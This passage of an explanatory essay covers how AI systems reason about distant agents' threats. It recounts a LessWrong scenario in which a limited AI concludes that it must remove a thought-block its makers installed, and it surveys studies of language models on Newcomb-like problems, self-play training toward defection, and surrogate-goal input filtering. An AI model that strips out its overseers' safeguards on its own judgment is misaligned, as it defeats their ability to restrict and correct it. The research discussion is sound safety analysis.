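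A later LessWrong post argued that a capable AI would remove the restriction. In its example, a limited AI wants to serve its makers, but it is already slightly more intelligent than they are and can't assume they are who they appear to be. It reads a science-fiction story about hackers pursuing a bandit whose slow replies suggest that he may not be on Earth, and sees a resemblance to its own situation. Then it notices that its thoughts stall whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences. Its makers probably added this block to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence posing as its makers would also have wanted one. The AI therefore concludes that its loyalty to humans obliges it to remove the block and check.

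The AI in the example can't suspect that a distant superintelligence installed the block without thinking about distant superintelligences, which a working block would prevent. The argument is more convincing for a partial block, which stops the AI from finishing a line of thought but lets it notice that it was stopped. That may be the only kind anyone can build. The post's writer admitted to giving only one scenario, and preferred to make the AI good at resisting manipulation, but admitted to having no idea how.

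People can take comfort in being unable to model a distant agent well, but advanced AI may not have that limitation, whether or not it shares human values. The comment on Raemon's post that raised this worry is almost certainly by Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, because it quotes, as the writer's own aim, a passage about improving civilisation's philosophical competence from *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai's (2018) post about influencing universes larger than ours.

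An AI that could read or prove things about another agent's code would belong in the bottom row of the table. It would not be safe even if it shared human values, because a distant agent could threaten to harm people (own illustration). Dai doubts that humans will soon solve the philosophical problems involved without help from superintelligence. He therefore wants AI systems whose philosophical ability keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' mistakes instead of merely deferring to their users.

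An AI that couldn't think about distant agents couldn't help with this. Yudkowsky's restriction was for early, limited systems, so the two proposals could apply at different times. But someone would eventually have to decide when an AI was ready to think about the subject, and deciding well might require some of the philosophy that Dai thinks people lack.

### How language models reason about linked choices

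Yudkowsky noted that his scenario is not dangerous to the extent that an AI can't model a dangerous mind or can't consider logical decision theories. The second inability offers little protection now. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. But it is easier for a model to name a theory than to act on it, and several groups have tried to measure how language models handle Newcomblike problems.

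The most systematic test of this is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions by a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40 percent of those right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

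Models that do better on the first group of questions tend to reject causal decision theory more often on the second. The correlation was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's, and 0.8 across all models. Nobody knows the cause. Some people suspect that newer models have learned more from LessWrong or text influenced by it, while others point to training on tasks that involve several AI agents.

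These results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a threat. According to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about an Anthropic model, the question set has only a few cases like XOR blackmail, in which evidential decision theory recommends paying and functional decision theory does not. A model could therefore give answers that favour evidential decision theory on nearly every attitude question and still reason like Fiona, who refuses to pay.

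*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, tested whether language models follow evidential or functional decision theory. All seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem. In a second problem, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. Six models said they would smoke, as functional decision theory recommends, and the seventh declined to answer. This is encouraging, because the same reasoning lets a person ignore a letter about termites. But the post is, by its own description, an exploration, and some answers changed with the stakes. When the large prize fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, two of the seven models switched to taking both boxes. Two models calculated that one box was worth about $990 and both boxes about $1,010, then made opposite choices.

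*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested choices in games more carefully. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which they were told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and each model gave ten answers at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six models defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven answers out of ten at 80 percent similarity, but never at 100 percent.

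Three models cooperated after reading only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The Gemini and Claude models even responded to scores based on random noise, and models that read each other's reasoning consistently judged themselves to be highly similar. Kundu and colleagues studied cooperation, not threats. But if models were equally easy to convince that their choices were linked to a distant agent's, they might, like the frightened reader in the table, change their behaviour because of an agent that had no reason to punish them.

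Training can also push a model towards causal decision theory. In one experiment, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. The researchers sampled a group of 16 attempts at each problem, scored each attempt against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If a share *c* of the group cooperates, a cooperator scores about 2*c* − 1 and a defector about 2*c* (own illustration). This training therefore always favours defectors, even though a group of cooperators scores higher than a group of defectors.

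After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from the evidential option to the causal one, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers had designed the training to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training.

A model that followed causal decision theory would be harder for a distant agent to threaten, because it would have a reason to comply only if it feared that it was a copy. But it would also be worse at cooperating with other AI systems. The informal check quotes a research project whose leaders also worry that causal decision theory would leave AI systems open to being exploited repeatedly.

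### Controlling what a model sees

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* deals directly with threats, but only ordinary ones that the threatener communicates. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and Bob isn't harmed if she carries out the threat.

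The researchers used 101 scenarios to test four ways of making a language model respond to the harmless threat exactly as it would to the real one. Giving the model instructions worked much worse than retraining it or dividing the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model first checks whether a scenario contains the harmless kind of threat and, if so, rewrites it to contain the real kind. It then responds to the rewritten scenario without access to the first two steps. The researchers separated the steps because the model might give in less often if its input showed that the threat was harmless.

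The last step keeps a fact out of a model's reasoning, as Yudkowsky wanted to do with distant superintelligences. The program around the model leaves the fact out of the text the model reads, so the model doesn't have to avoid a thought. This is possible because the threat arrives as a message. But a distant agent sends no message, so an AI would come up with the threat in its own reasoning, and its designers would have to recognise the thought there before they could remove it.
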